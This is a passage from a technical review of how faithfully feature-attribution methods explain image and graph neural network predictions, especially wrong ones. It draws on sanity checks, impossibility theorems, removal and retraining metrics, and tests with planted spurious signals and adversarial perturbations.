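Sixt and colleagues used this version of LRP to explain two classes for the same image, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two heat maps looked identical. When both were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, a measure of its total size, was 0.000371. If a network mislabelled a cat as a spaniel, maps this similar could not show why it gave one label rather than the other.

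Of the eight modified backpropagation methods in the study, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, avoided the problem. Black-box methods and methods that use the true gradient also avoid it. The methods that failed use the weights of every layer, so their failure weakens the claim that model-aware methods always explain the model's logic.

### What later work changes

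*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the data. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, saliency and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Chaszczewicz concludes that failing the original test does not prove that a method is generally insensitive to the weights. The failure may apply only to a particular combination of method, network and task.

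These findings can be compatible with the theory. If a network has learned not to use one of the objects, its early layers may barely respond to that object, and guided backpropagation could reveal this. Explaining why a network scored "spaniel" higher than "cat" is harder. Both scores come from the same early layers and differ only because the last layer combines the features differently. A method that neglects the last layer could therefore show which object a network responds to and still be useless for explaining its mistakes.

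*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) later broadened the concern. It reaches similar conclusions from milder assumptions and covers guided backpropagation, LRP and the related method RectGrad. It also cites evidence that many such methods are insensitive to changes in the weights but score well on tests that remove parts of the input. This is plausible, since a map that outlines the main object will mark pixels that almost any classifier needs. A good removal score therefore does not prove that an explanation depends on the particular model.

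The weight test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier designed to be interpretable, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

Loveland, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the test on graph neural networks in *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*. They trained ten networks to distinguish explosives from pharmaceuticals, which they did with 99% accuracy, and compared each with random networks 50 times. Explanations of the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.50 for saliency and 0.47 for Grad-CAM. The explanations therefore depended on training, but a correlation of 0.50 means the two sets of scores share about a quarter of their variation. That shared part must come from the molecule or the network's architecture, because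 the random network has learned nothing. Training the networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the node features lowered the correlation to 0.41 for saliency but left it at 0.47 for Grad-CAM.

Amara and colleagues do not include saliency on an untrained network among their baselines. Adding it would show how much of saliency's score on wrong predictions comes from what the network learned.

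### A limit that access does not remove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that applies both to integrated gradients, which needs the model's gradients, and to SHAP, which can work with a black box. The theorem covers every method that is linear and, like integrated gradients, complete. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

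The difficulty appears even with one feature. If its value is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose three models all output 1 at both points, but near the value 1, one model's output is rising, another's is falling and the third's is flat. All three get an attribution of 0, so the attribution cannot show whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

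In the general theorem, a user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model as one feature varies slightly around its current value. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

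A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing. The result requires these conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

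The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear. It also doesn't directly cover masks on the edges of a graph. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be extended to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but an edge has only two, present or absent.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also analysed an average case. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular datasets, saliency, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. On the image datasets, every method performed close to guessing.

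LIME does not use the model's internals, while integrated gradients does. The better methods all examined the model only near the input, without a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. This is compatible with saliency's lead over integrated gradients in GraphFramEx but does not predict it, because deleting ten edges is not a small change.

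Repeated queries can answer a well-defined question without any access to the internals. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature can change the output by at least ε when it varies over a range δ, and the output never changes faster than a rate L. After n random queries, the chance of missing a real effect is at most

(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five queries detect it about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of real effects without false alarms.

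*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which applies to every kind of explainer. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if snow and pine trees nearly always appear together in the training photographs, one network may learn to use the snow while an equally accurate one learns to use the trees. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change from one to the other, so it is not stable. A stable ranking must either misdescribe one network or leave the two features unranked, and so be incomplete. A version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the four-line proof. For someone explaining one network's mistake, stability is the natural property to give up, since the other network might not have made the same mistake.

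### When would an advantage be a bias?

A comparison is biased if it favours a method for reasons unrelated to how well the method answers the user's question. If a developer wants to know why a model called a husky a wolf, an explainer that finds the snow the model relied on should score higher than one that outlines the muzzle. If the user instead wants to know what makes the animal a husky, the muzzle is the better answer, and the same ranking would be misleading.

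Saliency's advantage on wrong predictions would therefore become a bias if readers took it as a finding about the phenomenon. The GraphFramEx scores make this mistake easy, because the phenomenon version of fidelity+ rewards an explainer for finding the cause of an error rather than evidence for the true label.

The comparison could also be unfair to other methods even when the question is about the model. Saliency measures sensitivity, which is similar to what fidelity+ measures, so saliency may have an advantage on fidelity+ that it would not have on a different test of faithfulness.

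Amara and colleagues suggest that explaining a bad model's predictions could make it easier for users to accept the model. But a faithful explanation of an error may make them less willing to accept it. For example, a user who learns that a model identifies wolves by the snow in the image has good reason to stop trusting it.

### Explanatory inversion

The opposite worry is that explainers depend too much on the model's output. An explainer might start from the label and highlight whatever happens to go with it. For a wrong prediction, this would produce a convincing case for the wrong label. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion and propose a score for it:

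IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

R is reliance on the output. It measures how closely changes in a feature's attribution follow changes in the model's output when that feature changes. F is their measure of faithfulness, averaged over inputs:

F = Σ_j a_j |M(x) − M(x without j)| / Σ_j |a_j|

where a_j is the attribution of feature j and M is the model. A higher IS means more inversion. (Their text describes a high R as a sign of less inversion, but the formula treats it as more, and they interpret their results in line with the formula.)

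To test explainers, they added a misleading feature to the inputs after training. In the tabular data, two of six features determined the correct answer. At test time, one of the other four became a noisy copy of that answer. For images, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture from one class, and for text, they inserted an irrelevant word into most sentences from one class. The models had not learned to use these cues, so a good explainer should have ignored them. The table gives IS in percent, before and after the change:

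| Method | Tabular (neural network) | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 25.7 → 42.3 | 46.4 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 70.8 |
| LIME | 26.8 → 43.6 | 53.8 → 62.1 | 58.0 → 58.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 27.6 → 44.7 | 44.0 → 54.4 | 62.3 → 68.0 |
| Occlusion | 26.5 → 42.8 | 45.6 → 58.4 | Not tested |

Integrated gradients had the lowest scores on images but the highest on tabular data, so using the model's gradients gave no consistent advantage. Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that reduces attributions that fluctuate while the prediction stays the same. It cut the increase in IS by about 1.8 percentage points on average.

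IS is questionable because it can make a correct explanation of the model look heavily inverted. In the wolf example, the model's output contains the term 3·snow, and occlusion correctly gives snow a credit of 3·snow. When the amount of snow changes, the credit and the output change by the same amount, so their correlation, R, is 1. Even with F = 1, IS would then be about 71%, although a model-focused explanation is supposed to follow the output.

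F has a different problem. It is a weighted average of how much removing each feature changes the output, so if removing any single feature changes the output by 0.1, F cannot exceed 0.1, however accurate the explanation is. Most of the increase in IS also comes from the fall in F. For SHAP on the tabular data, R rose from 8.7% to 12.6% and F fell from 64.8% to 41.5%. If R had not changed, IS would still have risen to 41.8%, almost the same as the reported 42.3%.

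The occlusion results probably do not show that the method worked backwards from the output either. If a model ignores a feature, occlusion gives that feature zero credit, and changing the feature cannot affect the credit given to the others. Yet after the change to the tabular data, occlusion's agreement with the truly informative features fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The network had probably not learned to ignore the added feature completely. If so, occlusion was faithful to the model in giving it some credit.

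Tan and colleagues tested highly accurate models and did not report wrong predictions separately. Their example from a real image dataset is a dog that the network classified correctly. To find out whether inversion is worse for wrong predictions, an experimenter would need to confirm that the added feature has no effect on the output, then compare the credit it receives on correct and wrong predictions.

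## Does the ranking of methods survive a change of metric?

GraphFramEx ranked explainers by deleting edges and checking whether the label changed, and saliency did best on wrong predictions. Other studies have scored many of the same explainers in different ways. Integrated gradients does no better than random edges in one of these studies and ranks first in another.

### When a damaged input changes the answer

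A model learns from intact inputs. Deleting ten edges from a graph, or keeping only ten, can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. The output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted edges did not affect the original prediction.

Suppose a model labels a molecule "toxic" when this score is above 0:

score = 2·nitro + 0.2·bonds − 5

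nitro is 1 if the molecule contains a nitro group (a small cluster of nitrogen and oxygen atoms) and 0 otherwise. Every molecule in the training data has between 18 and 22 bonds, so only the nitro group separates the two classes.

| Input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule with a nitro group, 20 bonds | 1 | Toxic |
| Nitro group alone, 3 bonds | −2.4 | Harmless |
| Molecule without ten unrelated bonds | −1 | Harmless |

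The usual fidelity scores rate the nitro group as insufficient and the ten unrelated bonds as necessary. Both results come from the bond count, which never fell below 18 in training. This effect is especially misleading when the model's original prediction is wrong. The model calls any molecule with 15 bonds or fewer harmless, so after a wrong "toxic" prediction, almost any large deletion would seem to remove the cause of the error.

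*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), a follow-up to GraphFramEx with the same first author, reports something similar in MUTAG, a real dataset of molecules. The network's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network labelled valid toxic fragments non-toxic. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also warns that a low fidelity score may reflect how poorly a model handles altered graphs. Its main evaluation instead uses human-annotated explanations, which have their own problems on wrong predictions.

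### Fine-tuning on the damaged graphs

GInX-Eval lets the model adapt to graphs with missing edges before scoring the explanation:

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every training and test graph.
2. The evaluator removes the top fraction t of the edges from each graph.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training, on the reduced training graphs.
4. The score is the model's error rate on the reduced test graphs.

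If f_t is the fine-tuned model and N is the number of test graphs,

GInX(t) = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[f_t(G without its top edges) = y]

A high score means the removed edges carried information the model could not recover elsewhere. In the toxicity example, fine-tuning on molecules with ten unrelated bonds removed could change the constant from −5 to −3. This would restore perfect accuracy and give a score of 0. If the nitro groups were removed instead, no fine-tuning would help, and with equal numbers of toxic and harmless molecules the score would be about 0.5.

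A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to this score if it occurs over the first tenth of the edges, but only 0.06 if it occurs between 80% and 90% of them.

Amara and colleagues tested six datasets: two of synthetic graphs, three of molecules and one of handwritten digits converted to graphs. They included a random ranking, a ranking that put the marked correct edges first, and an inverse ranking that put them last. On one synthetic dataset, removing the supposedly uninformative edges first reduced accuracy only without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore solved much of the distribution problem.

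Removing random edges reduced accuracy more than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion or PGExplainer. When the comparison used the top 10% to 30% of edges, depending on the dataset, gradient-based methods and occlusion had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene, one of the molecular datasets. GNNExplainer did better and was competitive with both the random and the marked rankings. But Grad-CAM and occlusion led on four of the six datasets under an ordinary faithfulness score that kept edges but set their weights to zero.

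On every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the edges marked as correct, so "no better than random" is a milder criticism than it sounds. Many edges carry overlapping information, so a random selection is likely to disturb some of it. The networks were also robust to missing edges. Removing half of MUTAG's edges at random still left an accuracy of 85%, and on the digit graphs the scores rose by only about 0.01.

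The result generally contradicts earlier rankings, but the methods do not split by their access to the model. Occlusion, a black-box method, did badly, while GNNExplainer, which uses gradients to train its mask, did well.

GInX-Eval does not retest wrong predictions either. It classifies whole graphs, whereas GraphFramEx concentrated on nodes, and it pools all test graphs and scores them against the true label. In the earlier example, a network labelled a biology paper "physics" because of link A, and link B was the only evidence for biology. If fine-tuning doesn't change how the network uses the links, removing A corrects the label and adds nothing to the GInX score, while removing B leaves the error in place and raises the score. An explainer that finds the causes of errors therefore scores lower. Fine-tuning may also correct the mistake by itself, and the score would then describe a model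 that no longer makes it.

### What counts as removing an edge

There are two common ways to remove an edge from a graph network. Deleting it changes the graph, so the network recalculates anything that depends on the number of neighbours. Silencing it blocks its message but leaves those calculations unchanged.

Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, which send 6, 3 and 0. The average is 3. Removing one neighbour gives:

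| Neighbour removed | Average after silencing | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sends 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sends 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sends 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The second neighbour matters if the test silences it but not if the test deletes it. For the third, the reverse is true.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two operations are equivalent for networks that simply add up messages. The operations can differ for graph convolutional networks, the type used in GraphFramEx, and for networks that weight neighbours by attention. To measure the effect, the researchers built two versions of integrated gradients for edges, one for each operation. They tested both versions with both operations, measuring how far the predicted class's score fell as up to half the edges were removed.

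They report 11 combinations of dataset and network for which the operations can differ. In nine of them, each version of integrated gradients scored higher than the other under the operation used to build it. GNNExplainer followed this pattern in only four of the 11, and repeated runs often disagreed. For integrated gradients at least, a test can favour one version merely because both define "removed" in the same way.

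More generally, a faithfulness score depends on which changes the test can make to the graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that an explanation can be highly faithful under one choice of changes and highly unfaithful under another. The paper also compares networks that produce their own explanations, including LECI and GSAT. On one dataset, LECI led GSAT in sufficiency by 81 to 78 when the test could replace everything outside the explanation with part of another graph. When the test only deleted edges, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

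Azzolin and colleagues point out that fidelity+ doesn't penalise irrelevant edges. A one-layer network reads only a node's direct neighbours, so in a chain of nodes, one edge is enough to explain the first node's label. But an explanation containing the whole chain gets the same fidelity+, because removing either explanation disconnects the node. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges from each explanation instead. Deleting one edge at random always removes the relevant edge from a one-edge explanation, but does so only a tenth of the time from one that also contains nine irrelevant edges.

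The test used GSAT's explanations, with either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. A randomised version of fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21 with the larger explanations, so it did not penalise them, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. Azzolin and colleagues show that if a network is injective, meaning it never gives different neighbourhoods the same representation, a strictly faithful explanation of a node's predicted label in a two-class task must include every edge within the network's reach. This holds whatever the network has learned, so the explanation would be the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

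### Scoring a method with its own operation

Occlusion ranks edges by how much the output falls when each one is deleted, which is also what a deletion metric measures for a one-edge explanation. If deleting each of three edges on its own lowers the output by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, occlusion picks the first edge, and no other explainer can score higher. For a ten-edge explanation, occlusion may not score highest, because it tested each edge separately, but it still has an advantage if the edges' effects roughly add up.

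GNNExplainer has a similar advantage on sufficiency, because it is trained to find a mask that preserves the prediction. *GNNX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for GNNExplainer's good results in its comparison, although no method led on every dataset. A good score also did not mean that the explanation was unique. On a dataset of film collaborations, GNNExplainer's sufficiency was stable across runs, but its ten-edge explanations from different runs had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.18.

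The deletion test removes the most important patches of an image first, and a faster fall in the class's score counts as better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, and a faster rise as patches are restored counts as better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp explanation maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion. Changing the grid size for the same explainer improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 (lower is better) but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

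A method can score well on both the deletion and insertion tests by searching for the pixels that change the output most, which may differ from those the model relied on in the intact image. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), an adversarial study of these metrics, compared a method called SHAPE with Grad-CAM on a photograph of a rooster. SHAPE did better on both tests, with a deletion score about 77% lower and an insertion score almost 50% higher.

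### Does retraining solve the problem?

Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in distribution. The best-known version, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model. If the explanation is good, accuracy should drop sharply. But Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR can make accurate explanations look worse than random ones.

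One reason is that input features can be redundant. An accurate explanation may highlight the snow that a model uses to recognise wolves, but a model retrained without the snow can learn to use pine trees instead. Kosan and colleagues found that graph networks often still predicted well when retrained without the parts of the graphs that the explanations highlighted.

Cai and colleagues identify another cause, which they call the Sign issue. In an example with 100 photographs of zebras and 100 of tigers, 90 of the zebras and 60 of the tigers have visible stripes, so 40% of the striped animals are tigers. ROAR removes the stripes from the zebras, where they support the label, but leaves them on the tigers, where they count against it. Every animal with visible stripes is now a tiger. The retrained model can use this clue, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation gets a poor score.

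Features that raise a class's raw score can still get negative scores like these, as the muzzle did for the "wolf" label in the husky example.

Cai and colleagues tested saliency, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on three image datasets. ROAR ranked all three methods below random when 90% of the features were removed. When Cai and colleagues instead kept the highest-ranked features and retrained or fine-tuned the model, integrated gradients consistently did best. Their fastest version adjusts only the final layer, with a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

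Integrated gradients does not always do well on the new tests. On Swin Transformer, a large image classifier, its results were almost the same as random. This may be because effects can cancel along the path from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives neither feature any credit, although changing either one alone would change the output.

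But Cai and colleagues' argument is also partly circular. They treat integrated gradients' first place as a sign that a test works, because theory predicts that ranking. They also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses to represent missing pixels. GInX-Eval, like ROAR, removes the highest-ranked parts first, so redundancy and the Sign issue could affect its results too. Cai and colleagues tested only images, so the size of any effect on graphs is unknown.

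The test is still unsuitable for errors when it keeps features instead of removing them. If a model misclassifies a husky as a wolf because of snow, an accurate explanation identifies the snow as important, so the test keeps it. The fine-tuned model must then predict "husky" from a picture of snow. It will probably fail, and that failure counts against the explanation.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also use retraining, but to reward explainers for finding causes that hold across different kinds of data. They train new networks to focus on the parts an explainer selects, then test them on graphs unlike the training data. The score is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network, so a rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 would score 5%. This is a reasonable test for explaining the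 phenomenon, but it would penalise an explainer for correctly reporting that a model relied on a misleading cue.

### The 2026 ranking

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on ten graph tasks, using about two million explanations. Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, removes or replaces parts of the input in the explainer's order and in random orders. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more, so a random ranking should score about 0.5. They also counted how many edges they had to remove to change the prediction, up to 100. These are the averages for classifying nodes:

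| Method | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Edges removed to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
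| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

The top-ranked methods are gradient methods, but saliency is not among them. Nerini and colleagues credit direct access to the model's weights, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because saliency has the same access and GNNExplainer also uses gradients. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly the change from setting that feature to 0, so input × gradient resembles a removal test more closely than saliency does. Guided backpropagation's 0.84 for edges is another reason for caution, since the method failed weight-randomisation tests on images.

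Nerini and colleagues do not separate wrong predictions from correct ones. Their models' accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, so the weakest got about 40% of its predictions wrong. They did not expect weak models to affect the results because their metrics ignore true labels. This keeps the evaluation focused on the model, but it does not ensure that an explainer works equally well on correct and wrong predictions.

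An earlier study reached nearly the opposite ranking. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, kept the top 25% of features or edges and measured how far the model's probabilities moved, averaged over a node and slightly altered copies of it. Random edges had the best score on most datasets. The table compares the results for two methods across three studies:

| Study and score | Random | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
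|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: change in probabilities on a large citation graph (lower is better) | 0.431 for edges, 0.529 for features | 0.528 | 0.430 |
| Amara and colleagues: accuracy lost after fine-tuning | Reference | No better than random | Competitive with random |
| Nerini and colleagues: edge pertinence for node classification | About 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Part of the conflict in the first row comes from the type of mask. Agarwal and colleagues define saliency through gradients of the node features. Saliency and integrated gradients both scored 0.528, almost the same as random features. They look worse when compared with random edges, because hiding features changed the output more than hiding edges on this graph.

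### What a comparison on errors should hold fixed

All these comparisons pool correct and wrong predictions. To find out which explainer works best on errors, researchers would need to control at least five things:

- Target label: every method should explain the same output, such as the predicted label's score or its lead over the true label. The metric should use that output too. Di Mauro and colleagues fix the class before removing anything, and they found that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change the result.
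- Explanation size: every method should select the same number of edges. Some methods give most edges a weight of 0, and beyond their last non-zero edge the order is arbitrary. GInX-Eval therefore compares methods only at sizes that all of them can fill. Several sizes would be better than one for errors with many small causes.
- Mask type: edge rankings should compete with edge rankings, and feature rankings with feature rankings. "Removed" should mean the same thing for every method, and repeating the test with the other meaning would show whether the choice matters.
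- Confidence: researchers should compare wrong predictions with correct ones in which the predicted label had a similar lead.
- Metric: researchers should choose it before seeing the results and add a second one that does not repeat any explainer's own operation. If they use fine-tuning, they should train towards the model's original labels and check that it still makes the same mistakes on intact inputs.

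The test also needs enough errors. If one method has a fidelity+ of 0.5 and another 0.4, the difference would be twice its standard error with separate samples of about 200 errors each. At the model's error rate on GraphFramEx's Facebook network, collecting 200 errors would take about 2,700 test nodes, but GraphFramEx used only 100 per dataset. Testing both methods on the same errors would usually require fewer errors.

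## Can explanations find the cause of an error when the cause is known?

Experimenters can test explanations of errors by causing the errors on purpose. Suppose they paste a hospital's tag onto X-rays of adults' hands, and a model that had labelled them correctly now labels them as children's. The tag caused the new label, so a good explanation should highlight it. This test doesn't depend on what people consider the right reasons for a prediction.

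The test needs two controls. Experimenters have to confirm that the model responds to the planted tag, since a model can ignore a tag that is obvious to a person. They also have to run the explanation method on a model that ignores the tag, because a method that highlights anything conspicuous would find the tag's sharp edges whether or not the model used them.

### Backgrounds and hospital tags

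In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals, it told the two apart with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

One test compared heat maps from 15 methods with a mask that covered only the background. The score was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, saliency 0.62, LIME 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58. A second mask weighted the background by the map each method produced for the background alone. With this mask, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98.

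The choice of mask also changed the ranking of the methods. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, had the highest score with the second mask (0.98) and nearly the lowest with the first (0.075). The score with the second mask partly measures a method's consistency with itself, so the first mask is the stricter test. With either mask, the two black-box methods scored about as well as most of the methods that use gradients.

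Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the second control. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of the training images. They measured a model's reliance on the signal with a "spurious score":

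score = P(f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the chance that adding the signal to an image changes the model's prediction from another class to j, and most of these changes create an error with a known cause. Models that relied on a signal had to score above 0.85, and ordinary models had to score below 0.1.

The scores in the table measure how closely the heat maps of tagged images matched a map that marked only the tag. A useful explainer should score high when the model uses the tag and low when it doesn't.

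| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation appears best when judged only on models that use the tag, but it also gives the strongest false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that ignore it. On bone age, integrated gradients separates the two kinds of model about as well, with a gap of 0.21 compared with 0.20 for guided backpropagation. On dog breeds, the gaps almost disappear, and the plain gradient matches the tag better in models that ignore it than in models that use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the tag caused an error. Removing the tag and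 rerunning the model would be a better check.

### When the user doesn't suspect the signal

A heat map can only highlight what is in the image, so if a model relies on a tag but the user examines X-rays without one, the map cannot highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation by comparing maps of untagged images from models that relied on the tag and from ordinary models. They concluded that the maps would not reveal a model's reliance on the tag.

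The numbers behind this conclusion are harder to interpret. On bone age, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so those three methods' maps did differ. But a user who had only the faulty model could not make this comparison. Two ordinary models trained separately might also produce different maps, and the study does not report how similar theirs would be.

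Errors can make an unsuspected signal easier to find. If the tag makes a model label adults' hands as children's, a user who examines those errors will be looking at X-rays that contain the tag. The 2022 study advises computing the explanation for the class associated with the signal, which for this kind of error is the predicted class.

The opposite error is harder to explain. Suppose the same model labels a child's untagged X-ray as an adult's. The missing tag may have caused the mistake, but a heat map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image. A map for "child" would show only the remaining evidence for that class.

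A model's reliance on blur was difficult to detect with any of the feature-attribution methods, even when the experimenters knew about the blur. This is partly because heat maps in general show where the evidence is, but not what it is. If a map highlights the background, the model could have used the blur, the colour or an object there.

The study also tested two explainers that don't produce heat maps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it failed on blur. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For all three signals, more of the top-ranked images contained the signal when the model relied on it. But the user had to start from an image with the signal and recognise the signal in the results.

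### Faults outside the input

Some errors come from the training data or the model's weights. To test wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in the bird and dog training set. For each mislabeled image, they compared the map from a model trained with the wrong label to the map from a model trained with the correct one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong labels.

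Some of the similar maps may be accurate, because the model may not have learned all the wrong labels. If its training accuracy of 93.2% counts agreement with the reversed labels, the model could have fitted every correct label and only about a third of the wrong ones. It would still have predicted the right class for the rest of the wrongly labelled images, so a map like the original would be accurate for them.

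Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight-randomisation test on VGG-16 to imitate a damaged model. Guided backpropagation failed again, and so did deconvolution, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and some versions of LRP. Methods whose maps do change could reveal the damage, but only to someone who can compare them with maps from the undamaged model.

Maps also sometimes failed to reveal that an input was unlike the model's training data. In some settings, a model's maps for such inputs looked like those from a model trained on them. For example, a classifier of birds and dogs might outline a handwritten digit much as a digit classifier would, so a user couldn't tell from the outline that the first model had no suitable class for the image.

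### Small changes to sounds and pictures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) used these alterations as known causes of error. Unlike a tag, the changes are nearly imperceptible, so an explainer can't find them just by highlighting whatever stands out.

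Their audio model decides whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. They altered excerpts until the model changed its answer, then used LIME to select the three most important segments of each altered excerpt, where a segment is a range of frequencies over a short period. They then added to the original excerpt only the part of the alteration within those three segments. If LIME had found the cause, this should have made the model give the wrong answer again.

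The error came back in 32% of the cases where the alteration had hidden singing and in 41% of those where it had created false singing. LIME needed almost 20 segments to reproduce nearly all the errors, while choosing the segments where the alteration was largest took far fewer. LIME therefore often missed small sets of segments that would have been enough to reproduce the error.

In a second audio test, Hoedt and colleagues altered only one, three or five segments. When a single altered segment caused the wrong answer, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of the 52 cases.

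For images, they attacked five ImageNet classifiers. The attack was extremely effective, reducing the accuracy of Inception v3 from 77.2% to 0.4%. They tested LIME, three gradient-based methods and nine smoothed versions of those methods, again adding back the alterations in the three segments that each explainer ranked highest. They divided the images in two ways, into irregular regions of similar pixels and into 16 equal rectangles. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed:

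| Classifier | Segments | LIME | Integrated gradients | Saliency | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Irregular | 68.5 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| AlexNet | Rectangles | 41.1 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Irregular | 44.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Rectangles | 17.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Inception v3 | Irregular | 40.9 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| Inception v3 | Rectangles | 15.1 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 |

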